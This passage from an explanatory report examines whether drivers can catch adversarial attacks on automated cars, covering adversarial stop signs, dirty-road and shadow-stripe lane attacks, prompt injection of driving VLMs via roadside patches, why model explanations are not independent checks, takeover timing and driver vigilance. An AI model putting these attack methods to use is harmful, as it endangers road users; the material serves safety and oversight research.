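The improvement is hard to attribute to the lesson alone. The attacked sign was at the third junction in both drives, so people who had watched the car run it the first time had good reason to be ready the second time. No comparison group repeated the drive without the lesson.

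It is also unclear whether participants took over because the sign looked wrong or because the car wasn't slowing down, since the car ignored only the attacked sign. The pilot study suggests that the car's behaviour mattered. In an early version, the attacked sign came second, and many people were surprised when the car failed to stop, then were more cautious at the next junction. In another pilot round, many struggled to make out the pattern. They reacted to the sign's red colour and shape from a distance, then paid little attention to it as they got closer. The researchers then brightened the scene and cut the speed from 45 to 30 mph, so the main results come from conditions that favoured the driver.

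After the first drive, 57 people correctly reported that the car had behaved abnormally at the third junction, but only 37 had taken over there. At least 20 people therefore either noticed the problem without acting in time or worked it out only afterwards.

Participants looked longer at a pattern called SLAP than at most of the others and rated it as more abnormal, but only 52% took over, compared with 81% for signs with an adversarial shadow. Both rates are higher than the 42% for the first drive and probably come from a different selection of runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. The shadow did not worry everyone, and one participant said after the lesson, "I noticed a shadow on that stop sign, but I feel like it's normal."

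Ma and colleagues also compared the participants' reactions with four standard measures of how much an attack changes an image. None consistently tracked gaze, reports of abnormality and takeover. A driver may notice an attack that a security researcher calls inconspicuous because its pixel changes are small, and may mistake a large change for dirt or shade.

The participants used hand controllers instead of a wheel and pedals, and there was no other traffic. They knew they were testing an automated car, and each drive lasted only a few minutes. The 42% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many drivers would stop at a real junction.

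### Is it enough to notice bad driving?

Drivers often don't need to know why the car has made a mistake in order to correct it. If the car swerves towards a truck, the driver should steer back, whether the cause is an attack, ice or a software bug. The Jalopnik tester whose Mercedes braked for a phantom stop sign didn't know why it had braked, and didn't need to.

A person can correct the car without knowing it has been deceived when the car does something visibly wrong, the right response is obvious from the road, and there is still time to act. Lane drift on a wide, empty road meets these conditions, as does needless braking with nobody behind.

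Errors are harder to spot when the car fails to act. A car that has missed a stop sign looks the same as one that hasn't started braking yet. In Avara, the simulated car braked at 10 m/s² by default. At that rate, it needs only about nine metres to stop from 30 mph, so a driver who waited to see whether it would brake might not find out until nine metres from the line. At a gentler 3 m/s², the same stop takes about 30 metres, so the driver would know much earlier that something was wrong. Cars that brake early and smoothly are therefore easier to supervise. Whether a driver can respond in the remaining distance depends on takeover time.

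Watching for bad driving also fails when the wrong action looks reasonable. If a false sign sends the car down a side road or makes it slow to 20 mph, the driver may assume that the car is responding to a real closure or a new speed limit. To notice the error, the driver has to know what the car should have done, which is easy at a red light and much harder on an unfamiliar diversion. If the false sign looks official enough, it may fool the driver too.

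The cause of a swerve can matter after the driver has recovered, because a driver who blames ice may switch the system back on and use it on the same road the next day. If the driver suspects the patch instead, they have a reason to keep control and to report it before another car arrives.

### Does it help if the model explains itself?

Zhang, Chen and Xiong asked participants what information they would want from the car to take over safely. Participants could ask for more than one thing.

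| Information wanted | Dirty-road viewers | Stop-sign viewers |
|---|---|---|
| An alert | 79.1% | 33.3% |
| An explanation of the AI's decisions | 46.5% | 19.3% |
| An explanation of the AI's errors or uncertainty | 41.9% | 14.0% |
| A request to take over | 25.6% | – |
| Explicit mention of the stop sign | – | 35.1% |

Most of these requests depend on the software detecting its own problem. One participant wanted a chime when the car could not detect part of the road, but the chime would not sound if the software did not notice the failure.

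A VLM can always produce an explanation, whether or not it has detected a problem. It produces both the explanation and the driving decision from the same internal representation of the image, so if an attack has corrupted the image, the explanation is not an independent check on the decision. If the representation corresponds to a green light when the real light is red, the model will decide to go and explain that the light is green. Asking the model whether it is sure is not an independent check either, because its answer depends on the same representation.

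Bayes' rule, which specifies how far evidence should change a belief, gives a way to measure how little such an explanation is worth:

odds of deception after the explanation = odds before × P(E | deceived) / P(E | not deceived)

Here E is a calm, coherent explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives one 95% of the time in normal driving and 90% of the time under attack. The ratio is about 0.95, so the driver learns almost nothing from the explanation and should be only very slightly less suspicious than before. An attack such as CAD makes this worse because it aims for a false but coherent account.

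A specific claim can help if the driver compares it with the road. "The light is green" is useful if the driver looks up and sees red. The driver's eyesight is then the independent check, and the explanation only directs attention to the light. An explanation can also expose a bad reason, as in the CHAI robot test, where GPT-4o's explanation relied on the sign. A person who read that in time would have had a strong clue, although a VLA's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the steering.

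People seem to treat a car's explanations as evidence about its driving. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) tested this with 232 participants in a simulated driving study. The driving was identical, but the explanations sometimes contained errors. Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their ratings of its driving ability, and more serious errors had larger effects.

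That is reassuring if an attack produces an obviously wrong explanation, but a fluent explanation could make bad driving seem competent. Kaufman and Kirsh did not test this directly, and they measured passengers' opinions, not takeovers, but it is plausible given that a bad explanation can make people think less of good driving. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a dissertation that includes the same study, adds that people were more willing to rely on the car when the driving was difficult, which is when a supervisor's doubts would be most useful, although they were less willing when they perceived more potential harm.

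Showing people what the software has detected may work better than giving them its reasons. Wang, Yan and colleagues put 48 drivers in a simulator and staged failures that set off no alarm. One display drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, another drew its planned path for the next three to five seconds, and a third showed both. Some drivers had no display. In a failure, the box around a pedestrian might be missing, or the planned path might run through the pedestrian.

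The displays of detected objects improved situation awareness the most, while the displays of the planned path increased trust the most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving situation awareness. These displays can help even when the software hasn't detected its own mistake, because a driver who notices that an object has no box around it can tell that the software has missed it. The viewers who wanted the car to acknowledge the stop sign were asking for much the same thing.

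The experiment was small, with only about six drivers for each combination of display and lighting if the groups were even, and the drivers were already familiar with Level 2 systems. The failures were also mostly of a kind that a display of objects can reveal. Prompt injection can leave every box in the right place, but a display of the planned path would still show the car heading for the pedestrian. That makes the planned path more useful against such attacks, although its main effect in the experiment was to increase trust, which can be a drawback in someone whose job is to catch errors.

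The most relevant experiment so far combined explanations with actual adversarial attacks in a Level 3 driving simulator. *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results in which the benefit of explanations appeared to depend on the type of attack, but its summary gives no figures. If the pattern holds up, a manufacturer could not assume that an explanation system that helps with one type of attack also helps with others.

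Explanations also take attention away from the road, since a driver who is reading why the car classified a junction as clear isn't watching the junction. Manhua Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator study in which 39 drivers preferred to receive more information, although it might slow their response to hazards.

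## Does a driver have time to take over?

A driver who recognises that the car is making a mistake still has to correct it before it causes harm. That is possible only if

t_notice + t_decide + t_act + t_car < time to hazard

The first term is the time from the start of the wrong behaviour until the driver realises that something is wrong. The driver then chooses a response, such as braking or steering back, and moves a hand or foot. The last term on the left is the time the car needs to respond, since brakes and tyres can't cancel its motion at once. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) describes how an attacker can succeed by causing the hazard either before the driver begins to act, or after the driver has begun but before the correction takes effect.

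### A worked example

For illustration, if a car is travelling at 50 mph and the driver's delay is 2.5 seconds, a common figure in simulation studies, the car covers about 56 metres in that time. Whether that delay is too long depends on what the car is doing wrong.

Suppose that the car steers towards the edge of its lane. If it is 0.9 metres from the line and accelerates sideways at a steady 1 m/s², it reaches the line after

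t = √(2 × 0.9 / 1) ≈ 1.3 seconds

The driver has to act slightly before the car reaches the line, because by then it is moving sideways at 1.3 m/s. If steering back can slow that drift at 3 m/s², the driver must start within about 1.2 seconds of the start of the swerve. After 2.5 seconds the car would be 3.1 metres off course, most of a lane's width. The car would take at least 2.5 seconds to reach the line only if its sideways acceleration stayed below about 0.3 m/s².

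A driver has more time when the car is approaching a slower vehicle. If a car travelling at 50 mph were 60 metres behind one travelling at 30 mph and failed to slow down, they would collide after 6.7 seconds. If the faster car also accelerated at 2 m/s², they would collide after about 4.5 seconds. A driver who braked hard after 2.5 seconds could avoid the collision in both cases.

A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake for a stop sign has little time to take over. At 30 mph, a car that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², has to start 30 metres before the line. If it passes that point without slowing, the driver can still stop at the line by braking hard, at 7 m/s², which takes 13 metres. The car covers the other 17 metres in 1.3 seconds, so the driver has to start braking within that time. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds, the car would stop about 16 metres past the line, possibly in the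 middle of the junction.

### Attacks on lane keeping

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of whether a driver can take over in time during an attack. It attacked automated lane centring, a Level 2 function that finds the lane lines with a camera and steers between them. The researchers designed a road patch that looks like a dirty repair but bends the lane lines the software detects. They targeted openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners can install in ordinary cars. It detects the lane with a neural network that is not a VLM.

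Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the patch pushed the car out of its lane in less than 2.5 seconds, which they describe as a driver's average reaction time to a road hazard. For typical American cars and lanes, leaving the lane meant a sideways shift of 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. They tested 80 scenarios from recorded drives, adding the patch digitally and calculating how the car's movement would change each later camera image. At least 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, in an average of about 0.9 seconds. At 1 m/s², the simple formula above gives similar times of 0.75 seconds for the local road and 1.2 seconds for the highway.

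The software had some protection against sudden errors because it limited each change in steering angle. One misread camera frame could move the car by no more than 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. The attack therefore had to work on many frames in a row, which is why the patches were 24 to 36 metres long. Against patches of that length, the limit didn't give the driver enough time to take over.

In a physical test, a printed patch produced nearly the intended steering angle, but at one-twelfth scale and in front of a stationary camera. In a Toyota Camry, the researchers fed false lane data into the software instead of laying a patch on the road, and the car hit cardboard obstacles in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking on. Nobody drove a full-size car over a full-size patch, and none of these tests timed a human driver. The result doesn't depend much on the 2.5-second figure,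 though, because a driver who took only one second would also have been too late for the average attack.

The driver could gain time by spotting the patch and taking over before the car reached it. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% chose to take over, even for the most visible version of the patch.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* assumes that someone can lay a large patch on a public road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a method that uses sunlight and a canopy on private land. The canopy casts a shadow across the road, and two slots in it let through bright stripes that lane-detection software mistakes for painted lines. In the CARLA simulator, openpilot followed the stripes past a left turn, into oncoming traffic and off the road. Stripes 35 metres long succeeded in 93% of cases on average. A Honda Civic running openpilot also followed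 real stripes into cardboard barriers, although the test lane was 1.6 metres wide, less than half the usual width.

The researchers compared the time available at different speeds with the same 2.5-second delay. One of their labels confusingly marks cases of 2.5 seconds or less as leaving the driver enough time, the reverse of what the criterion implies, but the effect of speed is clear. A car takes 7.8 seconds to cover 35 metres at 10 mph and 1.3 seconds at 60 mph, so at highway speed it would pass the stripes before a driver with that delay acted. The attack also needs strong sun at the right angle. For a canopy ten metres up, the sun was suitable for only about 9% to 17% of daylight in a typical year at five American locations.

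### What simulated drivers could prevent

Neither lane-keeping study included a driver who intervened. Zhou and colleagues tested openpilot in CARLA with a simulated driver who responded 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible anomaly. Their attack used malicious software inside the car to alter the throttle, brake and steering commands, rather than deceiving the car's perception. The car started at 60 mph and was approaching a slower vehicle when the commands were altered.

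When the attacker used fixed command values, this driver prevented 83.3% of the hazards from acceleration attacks but none from attacks that only steered left or right. The acceleration attacks took an average of 3.3 seconds to create a hazard, while the steering attacks took between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds.

The 83.3% figure overstates the driver's success. The driver's emergency response created a new hazard in 66.7% of the acceleration runs, for example by stopping the car in a live lane where another car could hit it from behind. When these new hazards are included, a hazard still occurred in 83.3% of the acceleration runs, which is the same percentage by coincidence. The driver did halve the number of collisions.

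In a second version, the attacker kept the commands within limits, so that neither the driver nor the software would notice them. Acceleration attacks now took an average of five seconds to create a hazard, twice the driver's delay. Even so, the driver prevented only one hazard in 1,440 runs across six types of attack, largely because the researchers had programmed the driver to ignore any command within the limits. A real person might well brake after watching the gap ahead shrink for five seconds. But the experiment illustrates that having more time before a hazard doesn't help if nothing prompts the driver to act.

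These results apply to perception attacks only to the extent that the attacks would make the car move in the same way. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated such attacks more closely by adding errors to the outputs of openpilot's perception model. They copied the size of the errors that earlier studies had reported for patches on the road or on the back of another vehicle, but didn't show the model any patches.

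The tests were closed-loop, in a simulator called MetaDrive, with the car travelling at 50 mph towards slower traffic. Chen and colleagues tried three attacks:

- The distance attack made the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 metres further away than it was.
- The curvature attack altered the curve of the path that the car was trying to follow.
- The mixed attack did both.

With no safeguards, all 360 runs with an attack ended in an accident. Openpilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, mostly when the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly.

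The simulated driver followed fixed rules. It braked 2.5 seconds after a collision warning, an unexpected acceleration, another vehicle cutting in, a speed more than 10% over the limit or a gap of less than about one vehicle length. It steered back 2.5 seconds after a lane-departure warning or after the car came within half a metre of a lane line. The researchers also tested automatic emergency braking, once with the same false distance the attack produced and once with an independent sensor. Some runs included a command check, which blocked acceleration and braking commands outside set limits.

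| Safeguards | Distance attack: accidents prevented | Curvature attack: accidents prevented | Mixed attack: accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Automatic braking only, false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Automatic braking only, independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver and command check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command check and braking with false data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
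| Driver, command check and braking with independent sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The outcomes behind most of these figures add up to 100%, but those for the driver acting alone against the distance attack add up to only 92%, so the driver may have prevented up to 48% of those accidents instead of 40%.

Automatic braking with its own sensor was far better than the driver at preventing collisions with the vehicle ahead, but it was worse than the driver when given false data. It also prevented about 40% of the accidents in the curvature attack, although it can't steer. In those runs, the car was speeding up towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes and stopped the car before it left the lane. On an empty road, nothing would trigger the brakes.

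In the mixed attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver combined with automatic braking and the command check prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the braking system, which they had set to override the driver. Their results don't isolate that cause, because they didn't test the driver and braking without the command check. The driver and the command check prevented just 38% without braking, so adding braking to that pair helped. A car with more safeguards isn't always safer, and the order of priority between driver and brakes needs testing.

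The team then repeated the driver-only runs with shorter and longer delays:

| Driver's delay | Distance attack: accidents prevented | Curvature attack: accidents prevented | Mixed attack: accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.3% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| 1.5 s | 55.0% | 55.8% | 70.0% |
| 2.0 s | 55.0% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| 2.5 s | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| 3.0 s | 43.3% | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| 3.5 s | 41.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

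Each percentage comes from about 120 runs, so differences of a few points could be chance. A quick reaction helped most clearly against the curvature attack, where cutting the delay from 3.5 seconds to one nearly doubled the share of accidents prevented. Yet even a driver with a one-second delay failed to prevent more than a fifth of them.

The low figures for the distance attack probably reflect the simulation's rules more than human ability. The collision warning may well have relied on the false distance, and without a warning the simulated driver often had little reason to brake until the vehicle ahead was very close. A person who could see the gap closing would have several seconds to react. The simulation therefore probably understates how well an attentive driver could respond to this attack, but it also assumes that the driver never looks away.

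The car's own response matters too. Together, the driver, the command check and braking on false data prevented 47% of curvature-attack accidents on a dry road. When the researchers reduced the road's grip by 75%, to represent ice, the share fell to 18%.

### How quickly people take over

These simulations use a 2.5-second delay to represent a range of human reaction times. In experiments, reaction time varies with what prompts people to act, and most of the research concerns drivers who receive a warning. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, measures takeover time from the car's request to the start of manual driving. A silent failure triggers no request, so takeover times measured this way leave out the time the driver needs to notice the problem.

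In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024), 104 participants took an average of 2.63 seconds to respond to a takeover request. They knew that requests would come and what they had to do. To estimate how long a surprised driver would take, Ansar and Farooq multiplied the average by 1.35, a factor from earlier research, and got 3.55 seconds.

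Drivers take much longer to take over when they feel no urgency. A 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton recorded takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical situations. Popular Science's *People are bad at taking over from autonomous cars* reports their advice to design for this range instead of the average. A car that gives everyone the average time will leave many drivers with too little.

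Researchers often give drivers much more time to take over than an attack would. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, the takeover request came when the car was seven seconds from a crash scene. Participants practiced for ten minutes and then had nine takeovers each. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) warns that drivers may react faster in such simulators than on real roads, where they go for long periods without having to intervene. Some participants in that study could predict roughly when a takeover would come.

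A warning can also come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars and found that the takeover request came on average 0.56 seconds before one left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. The same study cites an average takeover reaction time of 2.72 seconds. Both cars had reached the limits of their lane-keeping software without any attack, and they detected this only when they were about to cross the line.

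Silent failures are a better comparison for an attack, and drivers can respond to them in less than 2.5 seconds. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier laboratory studies in which drivers reacted within about one to two seconds when the car obviously needed steering. Their steering could take considerably longer to become stable.

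In a simulator experiment, Mole and colleagues made an automated car drift off its line in a bend without any alert, varying the drift from barely noticeable to severe. Drivers responded faster to severe failures, but not by enough to make up for the shorter time available. Their reaction times varied more when failures were milder. A statistical model fitted to the results predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

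The car drifted in every trial, and participants only had to keep it on the road and, in some trials, do a listening task. They took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. A commuter whose car has kept its lane for months would presumably take longer.

Even a fast reaction may come too late. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people used a simulated Level 2 system that reached its limits in a curve. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel, and all 32 entered the oncoming lane.

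This is the most direct human evidence that a steering failure can be too fast for a driver who reacts in well under 2.5 seconds. It also calls into question an openpilot safety rule that, according to Zhou and colleagues, should give the driver one second before a wrong steering command takes the car significantly off its path. One second is shorter than the fastest reaction time in the range reported for the curve.

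The same 32 people experienced phantom braking, in which the automatic emergency brakes came on for no reason. Pressing the accelerator would have overridden the brakes, but 25 people didn't press it, although half of the group had received information like that in a car's manual. The Jalopnik tester had an easier task with the phantom stop sign, because that car slowed gradually.

Takeover time also leaves out the danger that remains after the driver takes control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars, mostly on North American roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before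 it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

Those 1.2 seconds fall in the final part of the time condition, when the driver has control but the car has not yet recovered. They don't measure reaction time, because in 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the assistance switched off. The recordings include only actual takeovers, so they can't be used to count how often a driver should have taken over but didn't.

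A driver who takes over quickly may still steer or brake badly. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that reaction time only weakly predicts how well people control the car in the first seconds after a handover. The researchers tested 41 drivers using a model that accounts for errors in judging distance, strong reactions to objects that approach quickly, and a delay between deciding and acting. It predicted dangerous takeovers earlier than a version that didn't adapt to the driver. When an attack leaves the driver just over a second to respond, swerving quickly in the wrong direction is no better than swerving late.

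### The ten-second transition demand

At Level 3, regulators give drivers much longer to respond. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to detect when it can no longer continue and to issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started, though it can begin earlier after a severe failure. Mercedes' Drive Pilot also gave drivers ten seconds.

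Ten seconds is longer than most of the measured reaction times, though not all of Eriksson and Stanton's. It suits situations the software can anticipate, such as the end of a motorway, or a fault it can detect while the car can still drive safely.

If the software does not detect an attack, it will not demand that the driver take over, so the driver does not get ten seconds to respond. The driver may be looking away from the road and might notice the problem only when the car swerves.

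Detecting the problem at the start of the swerve wouldn't give the driver enough time either. A takeover request allows ten seconds to respond, but in the worked example the car crosses the lane line after 1.3 seconds. The regulation also requires the car to brake or swerve automatically when a collision is imminent, but the software has to detect the danger first.

### Taking over from an attacked VLM

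No published experiment appears to have measured how quickly real people take over from a car whose VLM is under attack. Avara tested people without a VLM, and the experiment with the Dolphins prototype vehicle, which did attack a VLM, didn't measure a driver's reactions. Estimates for VLMs therefore have to be based on the manoeuvre that the attack causes.

A sudden turn would leave about as little time as the lane-keeping attacks did. One of the roadside patches tested in CARLA made driving VLMs recommend turning into a concrete barrier at 85 km/h. If the car followed that recommendation, the driver would probably have little more than a second to take over, depending on how sharply the car turned and how far away the barrier was. A planner that limits sudden steering could give the driver more time.

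The other patch made the models recommend driving on towards a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h. A car braking gently, at 3 m/s², would need to start about 12 metres before the crossing. A driver who waited until then to see whether it would stop would have only 0.8 seconds to hit the brakes, assuming hard braking at 7 m/s². To stop in time with a 2.5-second delay, the driver would have to decide to intervene about 26 metres away, well before the car had done anything visibly wrong. That is feasible for a driver who sees the pedestrian early and already suspects that the car won't stop.

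Other prompt injections would unfold slowly. If a false sign sends the car down a closed but empty road, the driver may have half a minute to intervene, but a driver looking at a phone may not react in that time.

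## Will a supervising driver be paying attention?

Half a minute is enough time to correct a mistake only if the driver is watching. Supervising a Level 2 car means watching the road for hours while the software does almost everything right, and people do this badly. Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that drivers "are poor at monitoring automation" and often disengage from driving, sometimes for long periods. At the time he chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but doesn't regulate cars.

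### Why it is hard to watch a system that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers can't automate. The operator therefore has to watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation. Drawing on earlier research, she also argued that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Psychologists call this decline in attention the "vigilance decrement".

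Taking over is also difficult because manual skill fades without practice, and someone who has only been watching may not know what the process has been doing. The machine handles the routine work, so the operator takes control when the situation is unusual and demands more skill than normal.

Trust also grows when nothing goes wrong. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in a 1993 experiment on what they called automation-induced complacency. Participants did part of a simulated flying task by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. They caught far fewer when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They did much better when watching the gauges was their only task. Supervising is also meant to be a Level 2 driver's only task, but drivers can easily add another by using a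 phone.

Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, attributes complacency to expectation combined with fatigue and lower alertness. It also describes "familiarity blindness", in which drivers soon stop noticing information along a route they know. A commuter in a Level 2 car has reason to relax, because the route and the software's behavior are both the same as the day before.

In a study published in 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American insurers, followed 20 drivers on ordinary roads for four weeks. Some had cars that only controlled their speed, while others had Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also steers. After a month, the Pilot Assist drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small and Pilot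 Assist was far less capable than today's city systems, but a more capable system would probably give drivers more reason to relax.

### A paid supervisor in Tempe

Paying someone to supervise doesn't guarantee their attention. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software was not a VLM and nobody had attacked it, but it misread the scene while a person in the driver's seat was supposed to be supervising.

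According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before the impact and began steering 0.02 seconds before it.

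Uber had designed the car to rely on the supervising driver. Its software could not brake hard in an emergency, and a feature called "action suppression" delayed any planned braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Sumwalt told the Senate that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

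The NTSB calculated that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid Herzberg, according to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*. Police later staged a re-enactment in which the driver could see an officer standing at the spot from at least 194 metres away. A car at 45 mph takes almost ten seconds to cover that distance, but Herzberg was walking across the road, so she would not have been in the car's path for all of that time. The NTSB's shorter estimate is therefore better, and by that estimate even an alert operator would have had little time to spare.

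The operator was glancing away from the road for 34% of the trip, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Green's *Death By Uber 4* reports that the car had completed the same test route 72 times without trouble, and treats her loss of vigilance as inevitable. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for ineffective oversight of its operators and for doing too little about their complacency.

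Uber had 254 safety drivers in Tempe, and one crash can't show how many of the others were watching. But this operator had a stronger obligation to watch than an ordinary owner has, and a camera was recording her.

### What the Tesla investigations found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has studied far more crashes involving ordinary owners. Its main investigation concerned Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 combination of cruise control and automatic steering. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use.

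In 211 of these crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA examined 143 of them in detail, and in 109 it had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the impact:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
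| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds to react, about twice the 2.5-second delay researchers commonly assume, so their problem was attention more than time. In the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify what the driver did before the impact, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or started braking less than a second before the crash.

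These figures come only from crashes, so they leave out hazards that Autopilot drivers noticed and avoided, and can't be used to estimate what share of the software's mistakes drivers catch. NHTSA also excluded 377 of the 956 crashes from its main categories because the cause was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash.

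Some drivers seem to have lost track of what the car was doing. In another 111 crashes, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident, usually by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened within five seconds of the automatic steering switching off. It criticised Tesla's design for switching off the automatic steering whenever the driver adjusted the wheel. Other makers' cars paused it and then resumed, which lets the driver stay involved.

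NHTSA concluded that Tesla had paired a "weak driver engagement system" with software that drivers could use with few restrictions. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more prominent warnings and stronger checks, but said it disagreed with the regulator's analysis. By January 2026 almost 99% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

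NHTSA soon doubted that the update was enough and opened a new inquiry after 20 crashes in updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show whether the update lowered the crash rate, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system for city streets as well as highways. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. The first 58 reports included 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to a Xinhua story published by Sina Auto, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Complaints had risen to 62 by December, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving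 tech* (Ott, 2026). Many of the drivers said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that they must be ready to intervene at all times.

A separate FSD investigation is a closer parallel to a perception attack. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust that impaired the cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either didn't detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that in March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, a step that often precedes a recall.

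In these failures, the system gave no warning for at least part of the approach, even though the cause was ordinary and the camera image was visibly poor. An adversarial patch or a false sign leaves the image sharp, so it would not trigger a monitor designed to detect glare or fog.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths from partly redacted federal records. A system that was engaged during a crash didn't necessarily cause it. For example, Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported the NTSB's finding that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot.

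### How a car checks on its driver

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with driver monitoring, which usually works in stages:

1. A sensor in the steering system measures torque, the small twisting force of a hand on the wheel. Some cars have a touch sensor in the rim instead.
2. A camera facing the driver, often with infrared light so that it works at night, tracks the position of the head and eyes. Software estimates where the driver is looking.
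3. A timer starts when the hands leave the wheel or the eyes leave the road. If it passes a limit, the car shows a message.
4. If the driver doesn't respond, the car adds sounds or vibration.
5. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows down and stops, or switches the system off. After repeated warnings it may lock the driver out of the system for a time.

Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention. A driver can apply enough torque with one hand while reading a phone in the other, and an attentive driver with a light grip may set off a warning. Drivers can also ignore the early warnings. Fortune (2019) reported on a Tesla that gave its driver four visual alerts and one audible alert before it crashed. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds before the crash.

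NHTSA found that drivers in the Autopilot crashes had met Tesla's monitoring criteria at the time, but those criteria didn't measure whether the drivers were ready to brake.

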